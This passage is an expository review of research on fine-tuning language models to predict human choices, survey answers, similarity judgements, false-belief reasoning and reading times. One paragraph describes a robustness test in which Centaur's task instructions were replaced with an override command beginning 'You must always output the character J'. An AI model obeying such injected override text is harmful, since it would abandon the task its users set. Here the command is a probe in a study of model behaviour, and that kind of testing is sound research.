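These results are some evidence against the claim that next-token training is the wrong objective. The stage that relies on next-token loss over ordinary text produces the better predictor of people, and it keeps improving. The later stages, which aim at helpfulness and correctness, make the predictor worse. I don't think this vindicates the loss formula itself, since instruction tuning normally uses the same formula on different text. The difference seems to come from whose behaviour the text records. Centaur, which was trained with next-token loss on transcripts of people making choices, supports this reading. It predicted people better than its base model did on Psych-201 tasks it had not trained on (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). None of these comparisons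 included a model trained from the start on a different objective, so they cannot show that next-token loss is the best one.

Adding information about the participant hardly improved a model's predictions. Binz and colleagues put short interviews before the transcripts, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores when available. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and it was no larger in developmental studies, where age is known to matter. Perhaps a few dozen of a person's choices predict the next one better than a description of the person does.

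### How much is left to predict

Whether a loss of 0.44 is good depends on how predictable people are. Suppose that, given everything in the transcript, participants would accept a certain tree 70% of the time. The best possible model would assign acceptance a probability of 70%. The choice it rates more likely would be correct only 70% of the time, and its average loss would be 0.61. This loss is the entropy of the participants' choices, and it sets the noise ceiling, the limit on how well any model can predict them. A researcher could measure this limit directly only by putting the same person in the same situation many times without the person remembering or learning anything, which is rarely possible.

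Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, looked indirectly for the ceiling on how well models can predict people's choices. They fine-tuned fourteen base models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 using the same loss function as Centaur. If larger models stop predicting better, the remaining error may be noise.

On new participants in familiar experiments, model size made little difference. Fine-tuning improved a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, and the fine-tuned model with 14 billion was only 0.019 better. The comparable score for Centaur is 0.524, from the researchers' own reproduction on the same 38 tasks, rather than the 0.44 in the table above. Larger adapters could make up for a smaller model, since matching Centaur took 8 billion parameters with rank-4 adapters but 0.6 billion with rank-32 adapters.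 More participants would not help much either, since the last doubling of the training data improved the largest model by just 0.008.

Losses were higher and varied more between models on eighteen Psych-201 experiments that the models had not seen. Oh and Gobet concentrated on eight Qwen and Llama models that could process most of a session at once. Their losses ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments and from 0.788 to 1.033 on unfamiliar ones. Among the fine-tuned Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by 0.014 on familiar experiments and by 0.104 on unfamiliar ones.

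All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on familiar experiments, but only three did on unfamiliar ones. The untuned model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, at least as large as any of the fine-tuned models, so the comparison was difficult for the small ones. Still, a larger base model that has never trained on Psych-101 can predict choices in a new experiment better than a small model fine-tuned on ten million choices. The evidence for accurate prediction is strong for new people but much weaker for new tasks.

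Oh and Gobet propose using the small models to estimate the noise ceiling in familiar experiments. They grant that predicting a choice does not explain it, but a psychologist could examine the trials where the language model predicts well and a theory does not, to find out what the theory is missing. This works even if the estimated ceiling is too low. A plateau in the models' scores shows that people are at least as predictable as those scores imply. People could be more predictable, because all fourteen models share the same data, loss and kind of adapter, and may all miss the same regularity. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that possibility.

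### Survey answers and whole distributions

Social scientists often care more about how a population will answer a question than about how any one person will. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the SocSci210 dataset for this purpose. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all with representative samples of the US population. Each example lists a participant's attributes, such as age, race, gender, ideology and income, then gives the text they read and a question about it. The model predicts their answer, for instance a number from 1 to 7. Unlike Centaur, it does not see the person's earlier responses.

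The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and called them SOCRATES. They trained on 170 of the studies and tested on the other 40. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real distribution. With the answer scale running from 0 to 1, fine-tuning reduced the larger model's distance from 0.205 to 0.151. Before fine-tuning, it did no better than spreading the answers evenly over the scale, which gave 0.203. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored 0.174. Both starting models were instruction-tuned, which may have been a handicap, judging by Psych-201, and Kolluri and colleagues did not try base models.

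They also estimated how close a model's predictions could be expected to get to the real answers. They resampled each set of real answers 100 times and measured how far the samples fell from the original. The average distance was 0.125, so fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap between the starting model and this estimate. When the 8-billion-parameter model had trained on other versions of the same study, its distance was 0.063, below the corresponding estimate of 0.090. This is possible because the estimate describes typical sampling error and is not a strict limit.

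As the larger model's answers moved closer to the real distribution, its accuracy for individuals on unseen studies fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. This score gives partial credit for near misses, and 100% means that every prediction was exactly right. The trade-off is expected. If 60% of people say yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 60% of the time. A model that says yes in a random 60% of cases matches the distribution but is right about individuals only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Kolluri and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, training the model to prefer a person's own answer to someone else's answer to the same question. Accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the distance from the real distribution was 0.181. Developers therefore have to decide whether to reward accuracy for individuals or closeness to the distribution.

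Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, argue that a single recorded answer is a bad training label. Suppose a graduate student asked what matters most in a job would say salary with probability 40%, personal interest 30%, stability 20% and free time 10%. If she happens to say interest in the survey, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards 100% for interest. A model that fit this label perfectly would misplace 70% of the probability, and the error is larger for more open questions.

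One method builds its training targets from the answers of similar people. For a given student, it finds participants whose descriptions resemble the student's and who answered the same question with the same options. If five of the ten nearest chose salary, three interest and two stability, the training target becomes 50% salary, 30% interest and 20% stability. The method includes more people when answers appear to vary more, and uses only the recorded answer when a question has one clear answer.

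To test this, the researchers asked 193 annotators to answer 100 questions by distributing balls among the options in proportion to how likely they were to choose each. They trained on one answer per person per question and tested against the full distributions. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' distributions was 77.6% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Total variation, the share of probability in the wrong place, was 31.2% lower. Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes overconfidence much more severely, which probably explains its larger drop.

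The objection to single labels is the same as the one about "safety" and "protection", and it has the same limit, because a model that treats similar people alike averages their answers even when trained on single labels. The gains suggest that the model did not average enough after fine-tuning on 19,300 pairs, and the gains might shrink with more data. The test distributions also come from people's reports of how they would choose, which may differ from what they do.

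### What the predictions depend on

A person's past choices are a strong clue to their next one. Somebody who has rejected the last eight trees may well reject the ninth, and a model could predict this without using the leaves, the branches or the points. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested whether Centaur relies on past choices in this way. When they removed the psychological task from the prompt and kept the choice history, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models. When they removed the choice history instead, on other tasks, it underperformed. They concluded that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that makes it insensitive to the task.

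Liu and Ding took the four experiments in which Centaur had predicted people best, including the one about the gardens, and changed the prompts in three ways. The first version dropped the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record. The second kept only the sequence of keys pressed. The third replaced the instructions with a command that begins "You must always output the character J" and is meant to override all other rules. The command applies wherever the pair of angle brackets that introduces a response appears, so a model that obeyed would answer J every time.

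Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and it also beat Llama on two of them. When only the keys were left, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. However, Centaur predicted best with the original prompts in every comparison, so it does make some use of what Liu and Ding removed.

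I find the version with the false command the least convincing. Centaur is trained to predict a participant's choices, and the record in the prompt shows a participant who sometimes pressed other keys. Someone who had watched a person ignore the command twenty times would not expect them to obey it on the next trial, so ignoring the command may be good prediction. A better test would look at the first response, before the record contradicts the command, or collect data from people who really received such a command. Dropping the instructions is a fairer test, but the trial record in the garden experiment mentions trees, gardens, keys and points, and Centaur was trained on that experiment, so it could infer most of the task without the instructions.

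Both critical studies covered four experiments each. Oh and Gobet ran a broader test with their eight Qwen and Llama models on 27 experiments. They took information out of the prompt in stages and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss with the changed prompt}}{\ln k - \text{loss with the original prompt}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, so $\ln k$ is the loss from guessing. $R$ is 1 if the change leaves the loss the same and 0 if it reduces the model to chance.

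| Prompt | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| With the content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 |

Masking kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and cut the instructions down to a list of the available keys. Removing only the instructions reduced predictive performance slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding, while masking the content eliminated nearly all of it. Oh and Gobet attributed 75.7% of the total loss in performance to the content of stimuli and feedback, 12.5% to the instructions and 11.7% to the layout. They also confirmed Xie and Zhu's finding about choice history on two tasks with strong dependence between trials, but found that it does not hold on average.

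A model with no useful information should guess and score 0. To score below 0 it has to favour the wrong option with some confidence, so the masked prompts must mislead the models as well as inform them less. For example, a participant might press J, lose and switch. If the masked record shows that J earned "some points", the outcome looks like a success, and the model could predict J again. None of the models had trained on such prompts. The negative scores reflect only a small increase in loss over guessing. With two options and an original loss of 0.50, an $R$ of −0.12 corresponds to a loss of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Averaging ratios can also exaggerate the damage, because a slightly worse loss produces a large negative $R$ in an experiment where the original model barely beats guessing.

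This limits what the masking experiment can show. It refutes the claim that these models ignore stimuli and feedback, since masking them would then have changed nothing, but it does not measure how well choice history alone can predict people's choices. To measure that, a researcher would have to fine-tune a separate model on history-only prompts. Such a model would be unlikely to score far below 0, because training would teach it to guess when the prompt gave it nothing better to use. The second step of the four-step argument requires that no simpler source of information gives the same accuracy, and the missing experiment would test this for choice history. The masking results also come from models of at most 14 billion parameters, not from Centaur itself.

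Oh and Gobet added a test of whether the models use the order of trials sensibly. In one experiment, people see three objects and pick the odd one out, and the triplets are independent of one another. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the models' predictions, which is the desired result, but a model that ignored earlier trials altogether would also pass. In another experiment, people choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions here, as it should. However, the shuffled offers form sequences that could never occur in the real experiment, so the predictions may have changed only because the sequences were strange.

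### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole session

All the scores so far come from predicting one choice at a time, with the participant's real earlier choices in the prompt. Trying out an experiment on artificial participants is harder, because the model must make every choice itself, based on its own earlier ones. Exposure bias is therefore a concern, and Centaur's training does nothing to remove it.

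A model that predicts people's choices well may still not behave like them when it makes choices on its own. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times, staying with the first for 54 trials and then switching for good because the payouts have changed. A formula that gives a 99% probability to repeating the previous choice has an average loss of about 0.06 over the 99 choices after the first, far below the 0.69 from guessing. But when the formula generates its own choices, it switches about once in a hundred trials, at times unrelated to the payouts.

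Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task with two slot machines. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the two swapped. The choices to be predicted came from a standard learning formula, not from people. Centaur predicted them better than an instruction-tuned Llama of the same size. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it chose each machine about half the time. The instruction-tuned Llama behaved more like the learning formula, even though it predicted the formula's choices less well.

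The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, participants first make four prescribed choices between two slot machines and then either one or six free ones. People explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one, since they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as the cognitive model. When it made its own choices, it did not show this difference, and its choices did not improve over the trials as people's did. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people must infer a sorting rule that changes without warning, Centaur was worse than the cognitive model at both prediction and simulation. It had not trained on this test, and it kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones more often than people do.

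Binz and colleagues had reported better results from their own simulations, including on the horizon task, where Centaur earned about as much as people and showed a similar overall preference for the less familiar machine. In the planning task with the spaceships, its simulated participants varied in strategy much as real ones do. Some repeated choices that had just been rewarded, some took account of where each spaceship usually flies, and others mixed the two. The two sets of findings on the horizon task do not strictly contradict each other, because Binz and colleagues examined total earnings and a fitted preference for exploring, while Namazova and colleagues examined how choices changed with the number of trials left. The task was designed to detect whether people explore more when they have more time to use what they learn. A model can fail to do this and still explore as much as people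 do overall.

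## Predicting judgements of meaning and attributions of mental states

Choosing between slot machines draws on meaning only indirectly, because participants need to understand little more than the instructions. Psychologists can ask about meaning more directly by having people rate how similar two words are, pick the odd one out among three objects, or say where a character in a story will look for her keys. These answers depend on what the words and stories mean, so predicting them well would give stronger initial support to the second step of the four-step argument.

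### Comparing a model with people's ratings

Researchers can ask people and a model the same question and correlate their answers. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) did this with ratings, on 10-point scales, of sentences that included idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang. It also used representational similarity analysis, which computes the distance between each pair of sentences, once from people's ratings and once from the model's, and then correlates the two sets of distances.

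The method also works on embeddings. Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose people rate the similarity of cat and dog at 9, cat and car at 2, and dog and car at 1, while a model's cosines are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation is 0.99, even though the model places cats halfway to cars. A high correlation shows that the model orders and spaces the pairs as people do, but says nothing about the absolute values.

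The noise ceiling for such a correlation depends on how reliable people's ratings are. The reliability $\rho$ of the averaged ratings is how strongly they would correlate with the averages from a second group of the same size. A perfect predictor of the true averages would correlate with the observed ones at only $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.90 when the reliability is 0.81. A common shortcut is to split the participants into two halves and check how well their ratings agree.

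*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to 846 analogy problems ("A is to B as C is to what?"). The researchers turned each answer into a word embedding and averaged the embeddings for each problem, weighted by how often people gave each answer. The averages of two random halves of the human answers had a cosine similarity of 0.898. The closest models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, reached 0.825 and 0.824, so their answers were near people's in meaning but still distinguishable from them. However, averaging hides differences in how varied the answers are, since a model that always gives one answer can come close to the average of people who give ten.

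Results also depend on whether the question is about similarity or relatedness. A car and a bicycle are similar, while a car and a road are related but not similar. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) tested models on 659 word pairs that people had rated for both. The best single model, DeepSeek-V4, had an average correlation of 0.858 with people's ratings across the two questions, but 0.818 when the prompt asked for scores before reasons. Averaging the scores of three models beat each model alone on both questions, so part of each model's error was noise that averaging removes.

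People find it harder to agree on meaning than on form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on five-point scales. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.606 for similarity of form but 0.329 for similarity of meaning. But when annotators saw a pair again in reverse order, they gave the same meaning rating in 19 of 24 cases, so they may have had stable but different ideas of what makes two responses alike in meaning. Or the meaning ratings may have varied little from pair to pair, which lowers alpha. Two annotators were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time on meaning, almost as often as on form (84.1%). Either way, a model trained on one annotator's ratings could learn that person's habits along with the meaning.

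### Training on similarity judgements

Odd-one-out questions avoid rating scales altogether. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues published a model trained directly on 1.46 million such choices about 1,854 everyday objects. It gives each object a vector of non-negative numbers. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$ with vectors $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$, the probability that people pick $k$ as the odd one out is

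$$P(k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of people's choices, with a penalty that drives most of the numbers to zero. Forty-nine dimensions remained, and most were easy to name, such as being made of metal or being related to food. The model predicted about 65% of new choices correctly, compared with 33% for guessing and a noise ceiling of about 68%. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues applied the same method to 4.7 million choices made by a language model and a model that also handles images. They obtained 66 dimensions, many just as easy to interpret.

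Hebart's model has one vector per object, so it can't represent a new object or a sentence. Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019, is a network that turns any sentence into an embedding. One version trains on sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, minimising the squared difference between the rescaled rating and the cosine of the two embeddings. On new pairs from the same collection, its cosines had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with people's ratings, compared with 0.77 for a version trained only on entailment labels. This partly supports the third step of the argument, because a program can now score any two sentences for similarity. But the test used the same kind of ratings as the training, so it doesn't show that the embeddings capture other aspects of meaning.

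### Sentences on which models disagree

Very different models can also get similar average scores on ordinary sentences. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. It compared nine models, ranging from one based on counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, by how often each gave the higher probability to the sentence people chose. On random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly, because they tended to prefer the same sentence.

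A little algebra shows why. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which two models disagree, and $a$ the share of those pairs on which people side with the first model. The models' accuracies then differ by

$$d(2a - 1).$$

If the models disagree on 5% of pairs and people side with the first on 80% of these, the gap is 3 percentage points, which is easy to miss in an experiment. If the researchers use only pairs on which the models disagree, $d$ is 1 and the same preferences produce a gap of 60 points.

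Golan and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of sentences in which each sentence was probable according to only one of two models. In one pair, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to a question about Vernon Roche, a video-game character, than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand." ELECTRA gave the sentence about rust the higher probability, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it. On such pairs, six of the nine models (all but GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) predicted people's choices significantly worse than the noise ceiling, which the researchers estimated by predicting each participant's choices from those of the others.

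The researchers also made artificial sentences by replacing words one at a time to lower a sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as high under another. For example, they changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was at least as probable as the original under ELECTRA but much less probable under GPT-2. On pairs of these artificial sentences, GPT-2 was the only model not significantly below the noise ceiling.

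When people then chose between the original and altered sentences, they usually preferred the originals, even where a model had rated the altered version at least as probable. Every model scored below chance on these pairs. This suggests that a model's score is a risky training target. A search that changed a few words found sentences that a model accepted and people rejected, and training another model to score well could produce such sentences too.

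The search was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary text. The models are also old, and people were asked how likely someone is to encounter a sentence, not what it means. The method would still work just as well for comparing current models on similarity ratings or stories about beliefs.

### What people remember but cannot judge

A model can also contain useful information about people's responses that it does not output when prompted. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) studied how memorable words and sentences are. The memorability scores came from experiments in which people read a series of items and reported which ones they had seen before. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 out of 1, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56.

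When the researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to estimate memorability, the answers were essentially uncorrelated with the scores. After fine-tuning on 527 words or 625 sentences, the models' predictions explained 53% to 59% of the variance for new words and 45% to 49% for new sentences. Regressions on simple features explained 28% for words and 32% for sentences. The features for words were frequency, number of meanings and number of synonyms. Those for sentences included the distance between a sentence's embedding and those of other sentences.

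People are poor judges of memorability too. Clark and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.24 between people's opinions about which sentences are memorable and how well people actually remember them. So the failure of prompting is weak evidence of what a model represents. The low correlation is also a reason to base human-predictive objectives on measured responses, because people's predictions of what they will remember would be a much poorer target.

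### False beliefs

Ana puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. Ben moves them to a basket. When Ana comes back for her keys, where will she look first? Adults and most children aged five or older say the drawer. To work this out, one has to track where Ana believes the keys are separately from where they are, and update her belief only when she perceives a change. But someone who just names the first place in the story would also say the drawer. An experimenter can rule out this shortcut by adding that Ana watched Ben through the window. She should then look in the basket, but the shortcut still gives the drawer.

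In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of his false-belief tasks. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, responded by making small changes to the stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that she would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent. The final version of Kosinski's study, published in 2024, counted a task as solved only if the model got eight versions of it right: the false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of each of these four. By this standard, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do.

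Wrong answers can also understate what a model is able to infer. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs, but was worse at recognising that someone had been unintentionally tactless. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 inferred what the speaker didn't know but tended not to state a definite conclusion.

A model may also name a belief correctly and then fail to apply it. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with stories. In one, Mary carries a can of crisps to the till, unable to see that it is mouldy inside. GPT-4o was good at identifying whether the character was aware of the hidden fact. But it correctly predicted what the character would do next in only 49.5% of cases, and correctly judged whether the character's behaviour was reasonable in only 15.3%. Prompts that reminded it of its own answer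 about the character's awareness, or told it to think about mental states, raised these scores to 93.5% and 94.7%. All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the same distinctions apply to them.

### Beliefs inside the model

A model could answer correctly without an internal state that tracks Ana's belief, and it could have such a state without using it to answer. To look for the state, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activity. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models and could tell whether a story character's belief was true or false. But a probe may pick up a simpler cue. If the stories with true beliefs all contain a phrase like "Ana sees", a probe that detects the phrase will do just as well.

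Zhu and colleagues also shifted the models' activity along the directions they had found with the probes, and performance on questions about beliefs changed considerably. This is evidence that the models use information in those directions, but weaker evidence that the information represents beliefs, because the shift might make a model more likely to name the object's original location in any story.

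Nikhil Prakash and colleagues ran a more specific test on Llama 3 70B in 2025. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers copied selected internal activity from the model's processing of one story into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed as they had predicted. They found that the model marks characters, objects and contents by their order in the story. When asked about Bob and the bottle, the model finds the matching marks and then retrieves "beer". If the story says that Carla could see Bob, another mark connects the two characters so that, when asked about Carla, the model can retrieve what Bob did.

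This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on an internal record of who did and saw what. The stories were short and followed a fixed pattern, so the model might handle other stories differently. Sceptics could also object that the record is just bookkeeping, which might work equally well for questions unrelated to minds. This objection is weaker on the conceptual role view, because a state that changes with what a character sees and determines the answer about her belief already plays part of the role of a belief.

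### Forecasting a questionnaire

TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (August 2026) describes a paper in *iScience* for which Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy used GPT-4 to create two personality questionnaires. One drew on the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and the other on an astrology textbook. Before 600 people filled in the questionnaires, GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each question on a five-point scale. Its estimates correlated with the actual averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. It also estimated how strongly the answers to different questions would correlate with one another, and these estimates correlated with the actual values at 0.74 and 0.69 respectively.

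The Jerusalem Post reports Monsa's view that models have an innate understanding of population-level personality dynamics. GPT-4 cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody had given them yet. But predicting an average may not take much insight into personality, since few people will agree that they enjoy hurting others and most will agree that they value their friends. A correlation also ignores any constant error, so estimates that were all a point too high would score just as well. GPT-4 predicted average answers better for the astrological questionnaire, even though the questionnaire's items did not form the traits that astrology assigns to them. The researchers caution that predicting average responses does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

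### How much the wording explains

Answers to different questions can also correlate because the questions are related in meaning. Someone who says it is true that today is Monday will also say it is true that tomorrow is Tuesday. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues use this example in *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014) to argue that much survey research finds relationships already implied by the meaning of its questions. People who like working somewhere will say that they don't want to quit, whatever theory of motivation the survey is meant to test.

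The researchers measured the similarity of survey items with two early text-analysis programs, one based on patterns of words in newspapers and the other on a dictionary-like database. They then calculated how much this similarity explained of the variation in correlations between items, first by itself and then together with which scale, or group of questions, each item belonged to.

| Survey | Similarity alone | Similarity and scale |
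|---|---|---|
| Leadership, 1,649 people at a financial company | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership and motivation, 255 research staff | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership and motivation, 981 armed forces staff | 47% | 87% |
| Personality, 5,332 students | 0.4% | not reported |

Arnulf and colleagues fitted their formulas to the same correlations they wanted to explain, so their results are not forecasts. Neither program could reliably distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so the researchers used leadership theory to decide which pairs in the leadership questionnaire should correlate negatively. This gave the right sign for 255 of 264 negative pairs. Their regressions that included scales reproduced the average correlation between any two scales exactly, but a formula with a separate constant for each pair of scales would do so whatever the items meant.

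The theory doesn't explain all of the GPT-4 result because, as *Culture Blind Leadership Research* points out, it concerns the relations between items and not the levels of people's answers. GPT-4's estimates of the averages need another explanation. For example, GPT-4 may have learned what people like to say about themselves. The result for personality may be near zero because the wording of personality items does little to predict how people answer them, or because the programs of 2014 were too crude.

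Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, show that better training methods help. They started from a version of Sentence-BERT that also had trouble with opposites, rating "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32). They first trained it on sentence pairs with entailment labels, giving contradictory pairs negative similarities. They then applied a human-predictive objective to the embeddings, training the model on 74,339 pairs of survey items so that the cosine similarity between two items' embeddings would match the correlation between people's answers to them.

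Hommel and Arslan tested their trained model on 246 items from a wide range of psychological questionnaires, answered by 387 people. The model's cosines correlated with the observed correlations between items at 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the original Sentence-BERT. For correlations between whole scales, the trained model reached 0.83 and the original 0.50. After adjusting for sampling error, Hommel and Arslan conclude that their model explained 71% of the variation between scales from the wording alone. The model received only the wording of the new items, but it had learned in training how people's answers go together. The original model, without that training, explained about 25%, which is a better estimate of what general similarity of wording contributes.

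The model was weakest on social attitudes (a correlation of 0.34) and strongest on items about work (0.75). This makes sense if attitudes go together for political and social reasons that the wording doesn't reveal. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) tested whether a larger model could predict these connections, using a survey that asked 376 Americans about 64 statements. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58, though the two statements have almost nothing in common.

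The researchers then told GPT-4o how somebody had answered one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and each of five possible answers, and computed correlations between statements from the predictions. These correlated with the human correlations at 0.77, and at 0.72 when they included only pairs with dissimilar wording, so similar wording cannot fully explain the match.

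GPT-4o's correlations were much too extreme, clustering near −1 and 1, while those in the human data ran from −0.65 to 0.76. The method may explain part of this difference. If GPT-4o predicts 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the given answer rises from 1 to 5, the correlation is 0.87. People who gave the same answer to one statement would vary in their answers to the other, which weakens the correlation.

Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, compared models with people on a similar task, predicting the correlations between 249 pairs of personality items. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better than most individual psychologists and laypeople. But the median of the psychologists' predictions for each pair beat both language models on most measures. Evidently, the psychologists collectively knew much of what the models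 had learned, though each knew only part of it.

A model that predicts people well should treat agreement with either the climate or the gun statement as evidence of agreement with the other. In Hommel and Arslan's method, that means placing the two sentences close together. But the third step of the four-step argument requires a target that keeps different thoughts apart, so a target that better predicts people's answers to these two sentences will represent their meanings less well.

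## Training on human reading times

Reading experiments record how long people spend on each word of a sentence, whereas a questionnaire records what they conclude after reading it. In eye-tracking studies, a common measure is gaze duration, the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each new word, and the computer records the time between presses. The leading theory predicts these reading times from the same quantity that the next-token loss uses.

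### Surprisal theory

John Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. It holds that the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal for the reader:

$$\mathrm{cost}(w_t) \propto -\log p_{\mathrm{human}}(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Nobody can observe $p_{\mathrm{human}}$ directly. Psychologists used to estimate it by asking people to continue a sentence and counting their answers. Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that it would take millions of participants to learn how much more predictable "banana" is than "cassowary" after "I purchased a". Such differences matter if reading time is linear in the logarithm of probability, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.99% should then save a reader as much time as a rise from 1% to 99%. Researchers therefore use a language model's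 probabilities in place of the reader's.

To measure how well the substitute works, they fit two regressions to the reading times. One predicts the time for each word from its length and frequency, and the other also uses the language model's surprisal. The language model's fit to the reading times is the average gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal.

In the earlier example from Zheng and Shani, a Llama model gave "protection" a probability of 32% after "practice the following sun". That is a surprisal of 1.64 bits (with logarithms to base 2). Suppose the word has a probability of 2% in another sentence, or 5.64 bits. Its length and frequency are the same in both, so the simpler regression predicts the same time twice, say 200 milliseconds. If each bit adds 5 milliseconds, the other regression might predict 190 and 210. Now suppose readers of the second sentence take 240 milliseconds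 on average, and both regressions have a typical error of 70. Adding surprisal then raises the log-likelihood of that reading time by

$$\frac{(240-200)^2 - (240-210)^2}{2 \cdot 70^2} \approx 0.07$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For some other words the gain will be negative.

Real average gains are smaller. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) measured a gain of 0.021 nats per word for the smallest GPT-2 model on the Provo eye-tracking corpus. In a regression of this kind, an average gain of $g$ reduces the unexplained variance by a fraction of about $1 - e^{-2g}$, so surprisal accounted for roughly 4% of the variance that length and frequency had left unexplained.

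### Better models, worse fits

At first, better language models also predicted human reading times better. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, trained more than two dozen models on up to 42 million tokens and found that fit to reading times generally improved as perplexity fell. But models that only count short word sequences did about as well as neural networks with much lower perplexity. The researchers also scored each model on 34 tests of grammar and found no significant relationship between these scores and fit after controlling for perplexity.

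From around 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite trend. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) compared 26 models, including Meta's OPT family. The table shows results for four OPT models on Natural Stories, a self-paced reading corpus.

| Parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | Fit to readers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
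| 125 million | 109 | 15.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 68 | 11.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 58 | 9.6 |
| 66 billion | 49 | 7.8 |

Instruction tuning did not reverse this. It made the fit to reading times worse for some models and better for others, but in 32 of 34 comparisons the tuned models fit worse than the trend for base models of equal perplexity. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models also fit brain imaging data less well.

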